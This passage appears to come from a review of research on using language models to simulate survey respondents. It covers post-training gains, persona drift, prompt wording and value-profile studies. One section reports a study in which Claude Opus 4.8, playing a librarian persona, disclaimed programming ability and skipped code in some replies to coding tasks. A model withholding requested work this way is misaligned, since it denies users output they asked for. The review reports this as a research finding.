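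Dierking and colleagues reversed the damage by training the final Llama models only to say which answer matched which end. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default mostly stayed where training had put it. They point out that part of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Still, it means that a model can have a strong default and be able to play other personas, as Gemma 3 27B's answers on the Political Compass also suggested.

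### What ordinary post-training does to persona effects

Commercial post-training is less one-sided than this and includes training on many kinds of instructions. Zhou and colleagues measured its effect on personas in seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model with 7 to 9 billion parameters and its post-trained version. They varied 57 persona attributes one at a time, such as age, country, risk tolerance and sleep quality, across 226 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements.

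The average persona effect after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model. Ordinary post-training can therefore weaken persona effects a little or strengthen them a lot. None of these changes resembles the collapse that Dierking and colleagues deliberately caused.

Averages conceal what happens to single attributes, so Zhou and colleagues fitted a multiplier, which they call a gain. If x is the effect of an attribute in the base model and y its effect after training, both in log odds, the simplest prediction is

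ŷ = g · x,

with one gain g for everything. If church attendance moves the base model's answer about Sunday shops by 0.5 and the trained model's by 1.25, the gain on that question is 2.5. The richer version lets the gain depend on the attribute a and the type of question b:

ŷ = g₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ · x

There are 171 gains, one for each combination of the 57 attributes and three question types. The researchers fitted them by minimising the squared error on 181 questions, then tested them on the other 45.

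In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instruction tuning increased the persona effect in 157 of the 171 combinations, but the effect of gender shrank for all three types of question. The model's simulated men and women became more alike, which an overall measure of the persona effect would not show. Training that discourages gender stereotypes might explain the smaller gender effect, but the study doesn't identify a cause.

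On the 45 new questions, separate gains predicted effects clearly better than a single gain in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and the evidence for the other pairs was weaker. The improvement was small. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds, so even separate gains predict any single effect only roughly.

Three of the model families have published versions from between the stages of training. Scaling the effects of all attributes by a single gain described instruction tuning poorly, leaving 63% to 97% of the error from assuming no change. It left only 22% to 31% for direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In these families, instruction tuning changed which attributes mattered, while preference training mostly changed how much they all mattered.

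None of this carries over well from one model to another, so measuring how post-training changed the personas of Llama 3.1 reveals very little about Qwen3. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the overall strength of the gains from each pair to fit another pair, then compared them with a single gain fitted to that other pair. The adjusted gains predicted worse in 40 of 42 cases.

### New wording and longer descriptions

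The measurements also depend on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' original template addressed the persona line to the model. They rewrote it to describe the respondent in the third person and ask for that respondent's choice. In all six pairs they tested, gains measured under the new wording predicted answers better than the old gains did, even after an adjustment for overall strength. The old gains often remained useful when they replaced only the solved examples or moved the personas to another country.

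Most researchers have one finished model and no base version, so Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict a model's persona effects under the new wording directly from its effects under the old wording. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than assuming that the persona has no effect. In Qwen3, the old effects scored 0.28 unchanged and 0.81 when they were all multiplied by the same number. The rewording had changed the strength of nearly every persona effect but left their relative sizes mostly intact. In OLMo-3, rescaling did not improve the score, and only new measurements for each attribute raised it, from 0.70 to 0.75.

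Longer descriptions weaken an attribute's effect more drastically. When Zhou and colleagues placed a single attribute inside a full biographical profile, its effect fell to between 2% and 10% of its original size in base models, and to between about 9% and 13% in the post-trained Qwen models. The remaining effects were so small that rounding in the computer's arithmetic changed some of the results. If an experiment changes one line of a long biography and finds almost no difference, that does not show that the model ignores the attribute, or that the whole profile is a poor stand-in for a person.

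### Stronger responses and real survey answers

In the survey comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the more responsive version of a model matched Americans less closely in six cases out of eight. The comparison also covered questions broken down by age and sex, and the table shows how much choosing the more responsive version adds to the prediction error on these. The error is measured in nats, and a guess of 50% on every question scores 0.69.

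| Model family | Cost of choosing the more responsive version | Cost after calibration | Group differences in the right direction: base | Same, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.61 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo-3 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 60% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 54% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 54% | 61% |
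| Mistral | 0.07 (inconclusive) | 0.00 | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 63% | 61% |

An extra 1.26 nats means the post-trained Qwen2.5 did much worse than uniform guessing, which is possible only if it was confident in wrong answers.

Calibration corrects most of this. It divides all of a model's log odds by one number, which the researchers fit to real survey answers. In the Sunday-shops example, the model gave 70% and 40% where real teachers gave 60% and 52%. Dividing the model's log odds by 3.8 changes its answers to about 55% and 47%. Both figures are a little low, but the gap between churchgoers and others now matches the human gap. Zhou and colleagues needed only 32 questions with known human answers to fit the number.

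Dividing by a positive number cannot change which group is more in favour, however. Zhou and colleagues picked 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people, that were clear in one half of the human respondents. In the other half, 95% of these differences had the same direction. The post-trained models got the direction right for 57% to 70% of them, where chance is 50%. The base models did about as badly, and post-training made a clear difference only in Llama 3.1, where it helped. So post-training appears to cause the overconfidence but not the wrong ordering, which the base models already had.

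Even after calibration, the post-trained models covered only 12% to 29% of the distance between a flat guess and a perfect match on this test's questions. All of them have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the far stronger models now in use.

### Models that differ in compliance

Models from different developers also differ in how readily they take on a persona, with no obvious relation to capability. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to be characters such as Voldemort and Marie Curie, and scored from 0 to 1 how far each model identified as the character. With the Voldemort prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.43. On a combined measure, which includes whether the identity holds under pressure, Llama scored 0.96 and Claude 0.35.

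Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely refused the identity questions, but it often answered them as an assistant. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since it is the newest of the three models. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the cause is Anthropic's training of Claude's character, but they could not test this. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1 judged all the replies, including its own. Some of the pressure consists of asking the model to step out of character and say what it really is. A model that truthfully answers "an AI" might still fill in a questionnaire well as Marie Curie.

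The second comparison concerns what models do under a persona. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), Salomon, Israel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then their developers' flagship models, 12 programming tasks under several biographical personas. One persona, included only as a control, was Linnea, a research librarian whose biography doesn't mention programming.

Claude Opus 4.8 said in 55 of 60 replies, usually at the start, that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 replies contained no code. The share of tests that its code passed fell from 0.92 without a persona to 0.67 with one. GPT-5.5 wrote the code in every reply except one that hit the length limit, and its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Salomon and colleagues noticed the disclaimers only after collecting the data, so this part of the study is exploratory, but the difference is too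 large to be due to sampling chance.

GPT-5.5 did respond to the minimalist engineer persona, which made its replies 25% shorter, compared with 30% for Claude. That persona's biography mentions that the engineer's own code tends to be short, which hints at a style. The librarian's biography contains no such hint, so a model has to infer that she would probably not write TypeScript. Salomon and colleagues did not examine either model's internals, but they interpret the result as a conflict between the persona and the default habit of being helpful, in which the persona often prevailed in Claude and the habit prevailed in GPT-5.5.

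The two studies therefore rank the developers in opposite orders. Anthropic's model was the more resistant of the two when the test was whether it claimed to be Voldemort, but the more compliant when the test was whether it behaved like a librarian. The studies used different models and different personas (a famous villain and an ordinary professional), and they measured different behaviour. Neither supports a general ranking of developers, and a survey researcher would be unwise to choose a model based on either.

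The librarian example is also relevant to the worry that simulated people will answer knowledge questions too well. A model that behaves like Claude Opus 4.8 might avoid this problem by simulating ignorance, but it might also simulate ignorance of things that real librarians know.

### When the default already agrees

High persona adherence may only mean that the persona agrees with the model's default behaviour, not that it has displaced it. To separate these cases, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, turned characters from 40 books and scripts into detailed personas and had six models continue the stories from partway through. At 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice, they reran the same model without the persona, giving it only the character's name, location and factual memories.

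A judge model labelled each action by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross a line. It also read the persona, without seeing the action, and decided which label or labels the persona supported. Zhang and colleagues then distinguished two quantities:

- adherence: the share of choices in which the character's action had a label that the persona supported
- efficacy: the share in which that was true and the model without the persona did something with a different label

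On about three choices in four, the persona supported the model's default action. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome on fewer than one in five. Where the two differed, the default was usually more cautious, and on about one choice in six the model held back by default where the persona would have gone ahead.

In interviews, the characters consistently answered questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's score did not predict how much the persona changed the character's choices. The stories drifted towards flatter and cooler plots in which the characters kept their goals and waited. Only 7 of the 240 stories ended with a goal achieved.

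The efficacy figure is probably somewhat too low. With only five labels, two quite different actions can count as the same. The model without the persona also had the story so far, including everything the character had done under the persona, so it could have continued in the same manner. However, the personas were rich and the choices dramatic, so the personas should have had more chances to affect the model's choices than a line about church attendance has to affect its answers in a questionnaire.

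The same problem occurs in surveys. If a model's default answer on Sunday closing is yes, a churchgoing persona that answers yes gets a perfect adherence score even though the persona didn't change the answer. A persona who never goes to church tests whether the model will depart from its default. Without a baseline like that of Taday Morocho and colleagues, a model can score high on adherence simply because most personas in the sample resemble the assistant.

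## Does a persona last through a conversation and across tasks?

Assigned personas usually fade over a long conversation, even in models released in 2026. One early comparison found that larger models drift more, but it didn't assign them a persona. A later test with personas found the opposite. Personas also carry over imperfectly from questionnaires to other tasks, though stronger models tend to do better.

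Persona fading is a minor problem when the model answers one question right after reading the persona prompt, but a serious one in long interviews, simulated focus groups and any study where simulated people talk to each other before they answer.

### Values after small talk

Kovač and colleagues studied whether a simulated person's values stay stable when the topic of conversation changes. They tested 21 models from six families, the newest from January 2024, on two simulated populations: 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 well-known real people.

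1. They told the model whom to play, for example Gandalf.
2. A second copy of the same model played a human user, who opened with a fixed request about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess.
3. The two copies exchanged three messages.
4. The user's next message was an item from the PVQ-40, with the answer options in random order. Each of the 40 items followed the same conversation separately, so no answer could influence another.
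5. The researchers computed the persona's ten value scores, then repeated the procedure for every persona and topic with five random seeds.

A chat about chess should not change how much Gandalf values tradition. Kovač and colleagues borrowed two measures from psychology to check this:

- Rank-order stability looks at one value across the whole population. Do the personas who score highest on tradition after the chess conversation also score highest after the poem?
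- Ipsative stability looks at one persona. If Gandalf puts benevolence above tradition after chess, does he still do so after the poem?

Both measures are correlations between two orders, averaged over all pairs of topics. Suppose that four simulated people rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on tradition after chess and 2, 1, 4, 3 after the poem. Each has moved by one place, so the squared differences d² add up to 4, and with n = 4 people the rank correlation is

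1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.6.

The top two people are still above the bottom two, but each pair has swapped places.

No model reached this level of rank-order stability. The most stable was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, which scored 0.43 for fictional characters and 0.50 for personas of real people. Kovač and colleagues cite two long-term studies that found higher stability in humans over years than Mixtral's personas showed over a few messages of small talk. The human figures were 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

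The topics may not have caused the differences. Each persona had only one generated conversation per topic and seed, and two conversations about chess might have differed just as much as one about chess and one about grammar.

Model families differed widely in stability, and size does not explain the differences. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 0.28 on the fictional characters, while Llama 2 was among the least stable families even at 70 billion parameters. An earlier version of that Mistral model did much worse with the same number of parameters. Storing Mixtral's parameters at lower precision, which leaves their number unchanged, cut its score from 0.43 to 0.30. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the larger Qwen models were steadier more because of their extra training text than because of their size.

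### How personas converge

Kovač and colleagues tested longer conversations only with Mixtral and the fictional characters, because one simulated population takes about 300,000 queries. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 35, then levelled off. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout.

These two results are consistent if the characters become more alike. Each character keeps much the same order of values from topic to topic, but the characters increasingly share that order, so there is little difference left to rank them by. A further analysis confirmed that the personas drifted towards a similar value profile over the course of a conversation, a form of persona collapse.

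Ipsative stability is therefore poor evidence that a persona has lasted. A model that ignored its personas could still get a perfect score by giving the same value profile every time. Mixtral was more stable without a persona, at 0.84, than with one. A researcher who tested a model only as Gandalf, once after chess and once after a poem, might see the same values both times and wrongly conclude that the model was still playing Gandalf.

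### Do larger models drift more?

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drift more. They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, such as regrets, friendship and death, which psychologists used in the 1990s to build closeness between strangers. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the models filled in 14 questionnaires about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, which gave 40 scores. A score counted as stable if it did not change statistically significantly between the three points.

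Of the 40 scores, Llama 3.1 had 23 stable ones at 8 billion parameters, 6 at 70 billion and 7 at 405 billion. The count fell from 27 in the smaller Mixtral to 19 in the larger, and from 20 in Qwen2 7B to 16 in Qwen2 72B. GPT-3.5 had 7 and GPT-4o had 5, though OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

The main limit of this comparison is that none of the nine models had a persona. It measures how far a model moves from its default behaviour, not how well it keeps an assigned character. The small models were also stable partly because they answered as an AI and explained the theme instead of discussing it personally, which is no use to someone who wants to have the model answer as a retired teacher in an interview.

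The test for stability is also weak. If a model's answers vary a lot between conversations, the noise can hide a real change and make the model look stable.

Choi and colleagues attribute the drift to details that the model invents about itself. When a large model without a persona discusses its regrets or its mother, it makes something up. The invented detail stays in the conversation, and the model later treats it as a fact about itself. A small model that replies as an AI has no such details to build on.

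The evidence for this comes from reading the transcripts and analyzing their most typical words. Contracted pronouns such as "I've" appeared eight times among the most typical words for the largest model, twice for the middle-sized models and never for the small ones. This pattern is suggestive but does not quite match the drift. Llama's loss of stability came entirely between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while most of the increase in pronouns came between the middle-sized models and the 405-billion-parameter one. Choi and colleagues also did not test whether deleting the invented details from a conversation stopped the drift.

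If the explanation is right, assigning a persona should help, because it supplies a biography that the model would otherwise have to invent. Choi and colleagues tested this only on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, because both had drifted strongly. In Llama, the number of stable scores rose from 7 to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and to 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. In GPT-4o, it fell from 5 to 2 with the first group and rose to 6 with the second. The improvement in Llama may not be real, because each group of personas had 10 conversations instead of 20, and drift is harder to detect in a smaller sample.

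The setting itself probably contributes to drift. Personal disclosures were among the things that moved models away from the assistant persona in the conversations Lu and colleagues studied. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

### A longer test with assigned personas

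Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided most of these problems. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user's messages came from a fixed list, so no second model could cause the first to drift. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

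The researchers asked the same test questions at ten points in each conversation, from start to end. Persona adherence declined in both kinds of conversation, and on most measures it declined further in those where the user made ordinary requests. The characters' Big Five scores moved away from their reference values and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's replies from the model's default replies had fallen by 41%. Even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the available context, so the models still had room for the persona prompt.

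Larger models lost less. The models were Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 at 4 and 30 billion, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron at 8 and 49 billion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was treated as its own size class. A regression that allowed for differences between personas and model families confirmed the effect of size, but the loss was statistically significant even in the largest models.

This is the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found, but both results could be right. A larger model may be better at building up a character, so it would stay closer to an assigned persona but make up a character as it went along if it had none. Nobody has tested this directly by running the same sizes of one model through the same conversations with and without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' result is more relevant to simulated populations, because survey researchers assign personas.

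Newer evidence on models without a persona doesn't support a simple rule based on model size either. *ContextEcho* measures how much a long coding session changes a model's answers to questions about itself. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences may say afterwards that its favourite programming language is Python. On a scale from 0 to 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, moved 0.83 points away from typical assistant answers, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly moved. But the newer Claude Opus 5 moved 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly moved. The smallest effect in the main comparison was in Cohere's Command R7B, a small model that moved slightly in the opposite direction.

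How much a model drifted could not be predicted from its developer or from whether it was built for step-by-step reasoning. The scores depend heavily on which model judges, although all five families of judges rated Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The drift appeared early in the session and did not build up afterwards, whereas assigned personas fade steadily.

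### Reminders and training

Recent models still lose assigned personas quickly in free conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the persona prompt rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

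The study had no human comparison, and a real student might also show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on. The main analysis averages across the four models, so it does not show whether the stronger ones drifted less.

Leins and colleagues then tested several ways of slowing the decline:

- A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%.
- Repeating the whole persona prompt slowed it by 35% to 38%.
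- Specific instructions from a monitoring model slowed it by 87%. The monitor compared the student's latest symptom ratings with those from the first four turns, then told the model which behaviours to show more or less.

Even with the monitor, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9, partly because it had already dropped before the first instruction arrived. The monitor also used the model's own early behaviour as its target, so if the model plays an exaggerated student at the start, the monitor will preserve the exaggeration. The method therefore improves persistence but doesn't necessarily make the model more like a human student.

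Training can also help a model keep its persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B became less consistent as dialogues grew longer, while models trained with rewards for consistency held steady or improved. *Point of Order* (2025) reports a less uniform benefit in simulated civic meetings. On a measure of how recognisable each speaker was, fine-tuned models drifted less than prompted ones in 12 of 18 comparisons. Some of the drift in ordinary models may therefore come from what developers train them to do, and a bigger model with the same training would not necessarily drift less.

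A questionnaire may not reveal persona drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still described their persona correctly when asked directly, although their spontaneous behaviour had drifted from it. A survey at the end of a simulated focus group could therefore show no drift even if the participants had stopped acting in character halfway through.

### From answers to actions

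People's values should also show in what they do. Kovač and colleagues had their fictional characters choose how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give a beggar. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. These directions are as expected, but the correlations were weak. Even in Mixtral, the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3.

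*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) compares five kinds of task: surveys, essays, social media posts, single questions and short chats. It assigns personas by happiness, occupation, personality or politics, and checks whether the same trait shows up each time. It measures this with entropy, which is 0 if every reply shows the same trait and 1 if the replies are evenly split. For a trait with two options, a split of nine to one gives 0.47.

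Surveys, essays and social media posts were more consistent than answers to open questions, and a follow-up message in a chat improved consistency slightly. Some of the inconsistency comes from neutral replies, which Reusens and colleagues count as inconsistent. For example, a model playing a left-wing person rarely mentions politics when asked about music, but a real left-wing person might not either.

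Three Llama models allow a rough size comparison, though they come from slightly different releases. The table shows the average entropy for the assigned trait; lower values mean more consistency.

| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

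Most of the improvement comes between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Above that, only the personality personas became clearly more consistent.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including much stronger ones, on 2,460 tasks. Each persona is a profile with hundreds of attributes, and each task depends on an attribute it never mentions. A model playing a vegan, for example, might choose dishes in a survey, ask a chatbot for dinner ideas, order from a restaurant website or use a food app on a desktop computer. It passes only if everything it chooses is vegan. Code checks most of the results, and a judge model reads the free text.

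The median pass rate for food preferences was 81.2% in surveys, 73.0% in desktop apps, 68.1% on websites, and 49.3% in chat. For sports preferences, it fell from 66.7% in surveys to 34.4% in chat. For values, it was similar in both, at 86.2% in surveys and 87.8% in chat.

In the chat tasks, the other speaker follows a script that pushes against the persona, for instance by suggesting that the vegan have just one salmon night. The surveys include no such pressure, and these averages also compare different sets of tasks, so the fall on food is not simply an effect of conversation.

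Even setting aside the newer models, the good result for values is consistent with the low rank-order stability that Kovač and colleagues found. A persona passes if it picks the right option, so two personas can both pass while the difference between them shrinks.

For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues ran six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that exist in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, did about equally well in surveys (85.0%) and chat (85.7%). The drop from surveys to chat was generally larger in weaker models: 5.7 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 12.9 for GPT-6 Luna and 15.7 for the older GPT-5.6 Luna. In this comparison, the more capable models, judged by overall performance, kept their personas better under pressure.

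Passing in all four forms is much harder. GPT-6 Astra passed all four in 64.3% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Luna in 37.9%. Based on its pass rates for each form, Astra would have passed all four in about 52% of scenarios if its failures were unrelated, so some scenarios are probably harder than others whatever the form. Chance also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues reran identical tasks on two of the models, the outcome matched the earlier run only 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the form.

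Stronger models were also better at handling several traits at once. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of tasks that tested one trait and 40.8% of those that tested several, typically three. A model with a 72.1% chance of passing on each of three unrelated traits would pass on all three about 37% of the time, so this drop does not mean that the traits interfered with each other. GPT-6 Astra fell only from 83.6% to 80.6%, far above the 58% that the same calculation gives. However, the single-trait and multi-trait tasks also differ in other ways.

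General capability still does not determine the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score, 84.7%, and cost about a tenth as much per task as GPT-6 Astra. In one task, models playing a persona who distrusts social media had to choose apps for the home screen of a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 navigated the menus easily but picked photo-sharing and public-feed apps. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol chose encrypted notes and a weather app.

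## How much the wording of the prompt changes a simulated value profile

Two prompts meant to represent the same person can produce different value profiles. Larger models usually give steadier answers when only the order or labels of the answer options change, but they are not reliably steadier when the prompt conveys the person in a different form, such as a surname instead of a description.

### One persona, three prompts

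Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 earlier studies and found that persona prompts differ mainly in how they assign the role and how they convey the demographics. Their templates can turn one Hispanic woman into these three prompts, among others:

- Direct role, plain description: the prompt begins "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." and asks how "you" would answer the survey question.
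- Third person, name: it begins "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia who lives in the U.S." and asks how she would answer.
- Interview, category labels: it consists of an interview transcript in which the interviewee has already given her gender as "female", her ethnicity as "Hispanic" and her country as the U.S. The survey question comes next.

The three role formats and three ways of conveying demographics make nine combinations. These combinations do not describe exactly the same person, because prompts that use a surname leave the model to infer ethnicity. One model, given the surname Jeanbaptiste, which was meant to suggest a Black American, described a history enthusiast from Paris.

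The prompt's question wording, answer order and response format can vary too. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight response formats, from reading the probabilities of the first token to letting the model write freely and then classifying its reply. In a simulation of the 2017 German election, making the model write out one valid option instead of reading first-token probabilities raised macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.24.

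Value profiles are centred on the respondent's average answer, so new wording changes a profile only if it affects some values more than others.

### Value anchors

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested what a prompt must contain before a model's values fit together as a person's do. They used a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which divides Schwartz's ten values into 19. Six models filled in the whole questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts:

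- basic: the questionnaire's instructions and nothing else
- names: a title and surname
- demographic: an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- persona: a short biography that the model had written earlier
- value anchor: a phrase that expresses one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws"

Average scores were fairly easy to get right. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values by average score correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, in which care for close others is high and dominance is low. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception.

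Getting the right values to go together within each simulated person was harder. Rozen and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of values and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They rotated this map to fit the one for 53,472 real people from 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances that remained, so zero would be a perfect match. The table shows this misfit at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answers vary at random.

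| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the basic prompt, the models tended to either give nearly the same answers every time or contradict themselves on items about the same value. Nothing in the prompt distinguished one respondent from another, so the correlations reflected little but noise. The value anchor gave the best match, or tied for the best, in five of the six models.

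An anchor names only one value, but the others fall into place around it. The anchored value scores highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle score nearly as high, and the values opposite score lowest. Rozen and colleagues found that a sine wave fits this pattern well, which is enough to produce the human-like circle. If θᵢ is the position of value i on the circle and a is the position of the anchor, the persona's score on value i is roughly cos(θᵢ − a). When the anchors are spread evenly round the circle, the correlation between values i and j across the population is

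cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

This is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of a turn apart and −1 for opposites.

The models have evidently learned which values go together. But a population of anchored personas won't necessarily resemble the public, because the researcher placed a strongly committed person at every point of the circle. The five prompts differ in content as well as wording. A surname carries much less information about someone's values than an anchor does, so the table mostly shows how much the extra information helps.

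### From values to behaviour

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether assigned values carry over to behaviour. A typical prompt began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then defined power. Seven models answered the PVQ-40 under ten such prompts, one for each value. They also answered five questionnaires about donations, a charity game, helping others, everyday actions and the Big Five traits.

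For each questionnaire, the researchers correlated every value with every behaviour, both in the simulated population and in published human studies. They measured how closely the two sets of correlations matched, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over the models, the match was 0.78 for the charity game, 0.73 for everyday actions, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for donations and 0.39 for helping others. So the assigned values affect answers on other subjects, in roughly the human pattern. "Behaviour" here means only questionnaire answers and choices in a hypothetical game, so these results don't show what a model would do as an agent.

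The mix of personas also mattered. Human studies suggest that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When Yehudai and colleagues used the model without a value prompt to represent these people, the average match to the human value structure rose from 0.79 to 0.83. A model's default behaviour may therefore be useful in a simulated population if it represents only the people it resembles.

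Yehudai and colleagues did not compare different wordings of their value prompts, and they warn that the exact wording may matter a great deal.

### Five wordings of one questionnaire

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the wording by having five language models each rewrite the instructions for four tasks. One task was the PVQ-40. The other three used 15,000 questions based on 3,000 real-life dilemmas from Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions, and each action expressed a different value.

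| Task | Persona assigned? | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the PVQ-40 | No | 9.3% |
| Choose an action in a dilemma | No | 2.5% |
| Pick the action that fits a named value | No | 1.8% |
| Act as a person who holds the named value | Yes | 1.7% |

Each percentage is a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a score across the five wordings divided by its mean. For a value with an average rating of 4 on the six-step scale, 9.3% is a standard deviation of 0.37 points. A shift of that size could easily reverse the order of two values with similar scores, but it would rarely turn a high value into a low one.

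The PVQ-40 prompts asked about the model's own leanings, so the 9.3% describes changes in its default value profile. The only figure for an assigned persona, 1.7%, concerns how often the model picked the action that matched the value. Neither figure measures how much rewording changes a simulated person's value profile.

The gap between 9.3% and the other figures is also hard to interpret. A coefficient of variation depends on where the scale starts, so the same 0.37 points would be 12.4% if the ratings ran from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6. The dilemma scores average over thousands of questions, so rewording could reverse many individual choices without changing the totals much, while the PVQ-40 has only a few items per value. The rewritten PVQ-40 instructions were only loose paraphrases, with one asking about the model's "personality" or "inclinations" and another about its "reasoning patterns".

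Switching from picking an action to playing a role had a larger effect in some models. Four models picked the action that fitted the named value 88.7% of the time on average. When the models had to act as a person who held the value, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. Huang, Qin and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but some of it may be realistic, since even an ambitious person doesn't always take the most ambitious option.

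Switching to a different type of test changed a model's value profile far more than rewording the test did. A model's PVQ-40 profile had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the profile computed from its choices in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. By contrast, profiles from the English and Chinese versions of the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.95 or higher in every model.

### Interviews and names

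Lutz and colleagues tested their nine combinations on five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Their 15 persona groups combined five ethnic categories with three genders. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for all 15 groups. They also answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as members of the eight groups for which the dataset had human answers.

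To detect stereotyping, the researchers counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of a white or male reference group. Prompts that used names or interviews produced the fewest marked words in every model and generally made the self-descriptions within a group more varied.

The wording of the prompt had its largest effect on Hispanic personas. Every prompt was in English, but when OLMo-2-32B was asked to think of a Hispanic person, 99% of its self-descriptions were in another language. The figure was 2% when the prompt used category labels, and zero when it used a surname or put the plain description in an interview.

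On the survey questions, the interview format brought answers significantly closer to those of real group members in four of the five models. The improvement was modest. When OLMo-2-7B was given a plain description, its average distance from the human answers was 0.14 with a direct role and 0.12 with an interview. Names reduced stereotyping in free text but did not clearly improve the survey answers. Of the 44 earlier studies that wrote their personas in ordinary language, 30 assigned the role directly and only 4 used an interview.

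OLMo-2-7B matched the human answers best, with an average distance of 0.13. Random answers had a distance of 0.25, and both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than that on average.

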